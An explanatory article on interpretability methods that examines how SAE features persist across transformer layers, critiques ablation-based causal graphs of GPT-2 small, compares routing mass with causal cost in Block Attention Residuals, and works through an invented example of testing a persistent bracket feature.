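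Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features across many layers, on an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side, often fading gradually. The features' directions changed substantially across layers, even where the features remained strong. Some blocks must therefore have been changing how the stream represents these features, but a block can change a feature's direction without the model's answer depending on that feature.

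How long a feature appears to last also depends on how researchers match features between layers. Cho and colleagues compared feature directions in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small and found no close match in layer 1 for 86.8 per cent of the features in layer 0. From layer 1 to layer 2, the share without a match fell to 16.0 per cent. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* used a single SAE for all layers and found that individual features were often active at only one layer for a given token, although the researchers had expected features to stay active once they switched on. In GPT-2 Large, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) traced a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17, while a feature for local syntax gradually lost its match in later layers.

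### Causal graphs of GPT-2 small

In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a LessWrong post, David Udell tried to identify persistent features by intervention. He concluded that a few high-magnitude features are interpretable and causally propagate themselves through the model.

Udell placed an SAE at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. On one prompt, he set each feature to zero in turn, at every token, and recorded how the features in the next layer's SAE changed. He made each change an edge in a graph, kept the largest edges, and then dropped any that didn't join into paths of more than one step. His code subtracts only the feature's own contribution, so zeroing a feature with activation a and direction d shifts the token's vector by exactly −a d.

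Udell's main example is the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small continues with a closing bracket with 82.3 per cent probability. The method produced four graphs, one involving features for text inside brackets, two for words beginning with C, and one for acronyms. None of the graphs connected to layer 0, and Udell suspects that attention blocks write these features.

To check his interpretations, Udell ablated all the features in each path on a new prompt that matched the path's apparent meaning. As a control, he ablated feature 0 at the same layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the token that was most likely before ablation.

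| Path | New prompt | Favoured token | Normal probability | Path ablated | Control ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first path | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second path | The same | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

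The bracket and acronym paths affected the prediction far more than their controls did, which is good evidence that the model uses at least some of their features. The evidence for the C-word paths is much weaker, because their controls also eliminated "NET". However, the first C-word path lowered the probability of the second most likely continuation, "iti", by 10.4 points, compared with 1.9 for its control. The second path lowered it slightly less than its control did.

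At least one control feature must have been active in the C-word prompt, but Udell didn't match the controls for size, so differences in displacement may explain some of these results.

Udell inferred that the important features have high magnitude, but he did not report activation values or compare the activations of the features he chose with those of the features he left out. The inference is plausible because he ranked edges by the size of their effects on the next layer, and with this method a larger activation tends to produce a larger edge even if no block uses the feature.

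### Why large persistent features get large edges

Removing a feature changes the next layer's stream by

Δh_next = −a d + [F(Norm(h − a d)) − F(Norm(h))]

The first term is the missing vector, and the bracketed term is the block's response. If the block doesn't use the feature, the response is zero, but the next layer's stream still lacks the vector a d.

The next layer's SAE detects this shortfall. If eⱼ is the encoder direction for feature j, the input to that feature changes by

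−a(eⱼ · d) + eⱼ · (block's response)

Suppose the next SAE has a copy of the original feature with eⱼ · d = 0.9. Removing a feature with an activation of 20 lowers the copy's activation by 18, provided it started at 18 or more. Removing one with an activation of 2 lowers its copy's activation by 1.8. Both drops occur even if the block doesn't read the feature. Now suppose a block reads another feature with an activation of 2 and uses it to write a new feature with an activation of 6. A ranking by edge size would put this edge, with a size of 6, below the edge of 18 from the feature that no block used.

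Keeping only edges that form paths strengthens this bias toward persistent features. A persistent feature automatically gets an edge at every layer, and these edges join into a path. A feature that a block reads once and then erases may form a path too short to appear in the graph.

An edge between two different features is better evidence of use, but it can also arise automatically. If the second feature's encoder direction overlaps with d, removing the first feature changes the second without any computation by the block. In the "Copyright (C" graphs, for example, the acronym path and one of the C-word paths push the same two layer-11 features in opposite directions. The continuations may really be competing, or overlapping directions may partly explain the effect.

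To separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through a block, a researcher can remove the feature while holding the block's output at its normal value, then subtract the resulting change from the full ablation effect. The remainder is due to the block's response. That response doesn't necessarily show that the block uses the feature, because the block may be responding to the change in scale after normalisation. A response along the feature's direction, positive or negative, may also only mean that the block was erasing or refreshing the feature.

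Three of Udell's own checks bear on how far to trust the graphs.

- **Keeping only the chosen features.** When Udell zeroed every other SAE feature, the output became meaningless. He concludes that the strongest version of his hypothesis, in which each graph is a complete circuit, must be false. Zeroing thousands of features also removes their average contributions, so mean ablation would have been a gentler test.
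- **Random contexts.** He ablated the features on hundreds of short passages of web text, and the average effect on the logits looked like noise. Passages where the features were inactive must have contributed exactly zero, so the noise came from passages where some were active. In later work, Udell reported cleaner results from a larger sample.
- **Partial ablation.** He multiplied one layer-3 feature by a range of coefficients and measured its effect on a layer-4 feature. The response was almost linear, with one discontinuity. A vector that passes through unread would also produce a straight line, with a bend where the later feature reaches zero. A block that responded linearly would give a straight line too, so linearity can't distinguish the two, although a true jump would need another explanation.

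*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar inference about Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The paper ablated SAE features and found that removing one from the first layer significantly changed 200 to 215 features at each of the next five layers and 58 at the seventeenth. It concludes that the entire network depends on information in these early features. But even if no block read the removed vector, it would be missing from all later layers, and its absence could change any feature whose encoder direction overlapped with it.

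The same problem affects one of Cho and colleagues' measurements. They removed single-token features and estimated the effect at later layers by applying the model's output matrix directly to the residual stream. In two Gemma models with 26 layers, removing features from the first quarter of layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as removing them from the last quarter. If the total is a sum over later layers, much of this gap arises simply because features in the first quarter have roughly eight times as many layers after them.

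Selecting features by their effect on the output avoids automatic edges. *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* does this in a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare. At each layer, it uses a form of resample ablation to find a set of features that keeps the output's Kullback–Leibler divergence within a target.

### The same feature can be used in one task and ignored in another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers give an example of a feature that is present without being used. For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the residual stream along which a small change makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts so the direction would capture a general tendency.

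Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language, such as Spanish, with four types of task. The direction for the language's name was active at similar rates in all four. They then swapped the amounts of activation along the "Spanish" and "French" directions at the question's tokens. This changed the model's answer from Spanish to French when the task was to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. Results were similar across eight passages.

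A feature can be present without the model using it for a particular task. Continuing the passage still required information about its language, which the model must have obtained from elsewhere in the stream. An ablation tested only on text continuation would have made the "Spanish" direction look useless.

The researchers also split each concept's vector into a small part, built from at most 16 of these word directions, and a larger remainder. The small part held 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same length and used each to swap the item represented in the model for another. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

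Some of this advantage is built in, because the researchers defined the word directions by their effect on the model's words. A harder test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the word-direction part of the intermediate concept's representation changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28 per cent.

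### Routing weights in Block Attention Residuals

In an ordinary transformer, every earlier output remains in the stream with a fixed weight of one. In Block Attention Residuals, a recent alternative, each attention or MLP block has its own learned weights for combining earlier sources, which are the embedding and a summary of each completed group of layers. The weights sum to one, and a source's average weight is called its routing mass.

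*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tests whether routing mass predicts causal importance in a 0.6-billion-parameter model of this type. On each of 200 synthetic prompts, the model had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The table shows the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

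| Source | Mass in attention | Cost in attention | Mass in MLPs | Cost in MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Most recent completed group | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older completed groups | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Current group of layers | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

The source with the most mass did not have the highest cost in either kind of block. In the MLPs, the embedding had less than half the mass of the current group but about five times the cost. Across the eight combinations in the table, the rank correlation between mass and cost is about 0.74, so mass predicts the rough order of costs better than it predicts which source matters most or how large its effect is.

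The two columns also cover different tokens and prompts. Javadov averaged mass at the final answer token on prompts the model solved, while the ablations applied to every token in all 200 prompts. Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the MLPs in the first third of the network, and averaging over all layers at one token can understate an effect concentrated in a few of them.

The summary of the most recently completed group of layers had appreciable mass but almost no average effect. Removing it from both attention and MLPs changed accuracy from 54.0 to 54.5 per cent and lowered the correct answer's log-probability by only 0.076. But the model chose a different answer on 9 per cent of prompts, so some individual effects probably cancelled in the average. A summary can also become useful later, because it joins the older summaries once the model completes another group, and attention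 in the last third of the network depends on those.

Routing mass differs from activation norm. If a source has weight α and vector v, its contribution has length α|v|. A source with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 100 therefore contributes more (length 10) than one with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 10 (length 6). Javadov's experiment is thus a parallel case, in which another easily observed quantity is an unreliable guide to causal effects, rather than a direct test of activation size.

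### Classifying one persistent feature

In an invented example, layer 6 of a 24-layer model writes an SAE feature at the token "(", and the feature keeps an activation of 30 until the last layer. A researcher wants to know whether the feature helps the model predict ")" several tokens later.

Testing the feature at the opening bracket has an advantage over testing it at the final token, because there the feature can't affect the later prediction directly. The vectors of different tokens interact only through attention, so if removing the feature changes that prediction, some later attention head must have responded to the change.

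To make the contrasting prompt, the researcher replaces the bracket with a comma, which lowers the feature's activation to zero. The reference set for mean and resample ablation contains equal numbers of bracket and comma sentences, so its mean activation is 15. The researcher tests only the bracket sentences and measures how far the logit of ")" falls relative to the logit of ",".

| Test after layer 6 | Replacement value | Displacement | Fall in the logit gap |
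|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Mean ablation | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Resample ablation | 0 or 30, equally often | 30 or 0 | 1.5 on average |
| Patch from the comma sentence | 0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Removal of another feature of the same size | Not applicable | 30 | 0.2 |

Like zero ablation, mean and resample ablation do damage, so the feature's variation between bracket and comma sentences matters. The patch's result matches that of zero ablation because zero is the feature's natural value when there is no bracket. The equal-size control has little effect, so a displacement of 30 doesn't explain the result on its own. These results suggest that the feature carries information about the bracket that later layers use.

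If only zero ablation had done damage, the feature would be more like a massive activation, a persistent constant that the model depends on. Mean and resample ablation would also make the feature look constant if the reference set contained only bracket sentences, because every replacement value would be 30.

A good control should also have the same angle to the residual stream vector h as the feature does. Normalisation cancels movement along h, so two displacements of length 30 can have very different effects on the next block's input. If a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with h, only 18 of the 30 units are perpendicular to h, compared with all 30 when the similarity is zero.

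The researcher then repeats the zero ablation after successive layers. Removing the feature after layer 10 leaves layers 1 to 10 unaffected, so the effect can only come from later layers.

| Layer after which the feature is removed | Activation | Fall in the logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 30 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 30 | 0 |
| 22 | 30 | 0 |

The effect of removing the feature stays at 3.0 through layer 10, so layers 7 to 10 apparently don't use the feature for this prediction. The effect then falls by 1.9 between layers 10 and 14 and by the remaining 1.1 between layers 14 and 18. The last layer that uses the feature must therefore be one of layers 15 to 18, and removing the feature after each of them would show which. After that layer, the feature keeps the same activation but has no measurable effect on the prediction.

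Ablating a feature at an early layer may have little effect even though the model depends on it, because a later layer may write the feature again. Self-repair can have the same result, since an early ablation leaves more layers to compensate. A larger effect from ablating the feature at later layers would be a sign of either. To test a single block, a researcher can remove the feature from that block's input and leave it in the residual stream for all the others.

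In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that removing single-token features from the last quarter of layers lowered the target token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them from the first quarter. Their SAEs have different features at each layer, so the comparison doesn't follow any one feature across layers and can't show when the model stops using it.

The last layer where the model uses a feature can also differ between tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude needs word directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it. Naming the concept depends on those directions in late layers. A test that only asked the model to name the concept would therefore miss the earlier use.
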